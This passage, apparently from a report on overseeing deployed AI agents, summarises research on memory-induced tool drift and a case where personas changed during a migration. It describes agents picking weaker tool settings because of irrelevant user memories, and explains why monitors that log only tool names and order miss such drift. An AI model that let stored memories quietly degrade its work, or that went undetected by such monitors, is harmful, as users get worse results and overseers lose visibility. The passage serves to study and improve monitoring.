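Even without an attack or an update, instances of one type can come to behave differently because they store different memories of their users. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant personal memories change how agents use tools in work tasks. In one example, an agent chose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue because it had a memory that the user skims novels.

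The researchers built 105 such scenarios and ran each with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They counted how many of the important settings became worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12% of the settings, while memories that showed a trait worsened 38 to 83%. The effect also appeared when three common memory systems selected what to store and retrieve.

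These figures measure the models' susceptibility, not how often the problem occurs, because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from words the memories shared with the tool settings. When the researchers replaced each set of memories with one from another scenario about the same trait, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

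A monitor that records only the names and order of tool calls would miss this drift, because the agent calls the same tool with a different setting. Recording every setting would expose more private information, but the operator may need to record only a few settings. Dabas and colleagues ran an automated scanner on 6,062 public tools, and it flagged 10% as having vulnerable settings. They checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and could induce drift in 42 of the flagged ones and three of the unflagged ones. If an instance's settings have changed, running the same probes with and without its memories can show whether the memories caused the change.

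Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant memories only partly works. For GPT-5.4, this instruction reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, but the share with neutral memories was 7%.

The specification can also change without a new model. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes a system in which three of six personas disappeared during a migration and others took their place. The system searches an archive of about 6,900 documents, and each persona's specification determines what it looks for and what it gives less weight. Replacing a persona can therefore change which documents users receive. The replacements were in place before anyone used the migrated system, so a baseline learned from its first users would have included the fault. Counting the personas would not have revealed it either, because there were still six. The paper does not report whether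 the system's measured profile shifted.
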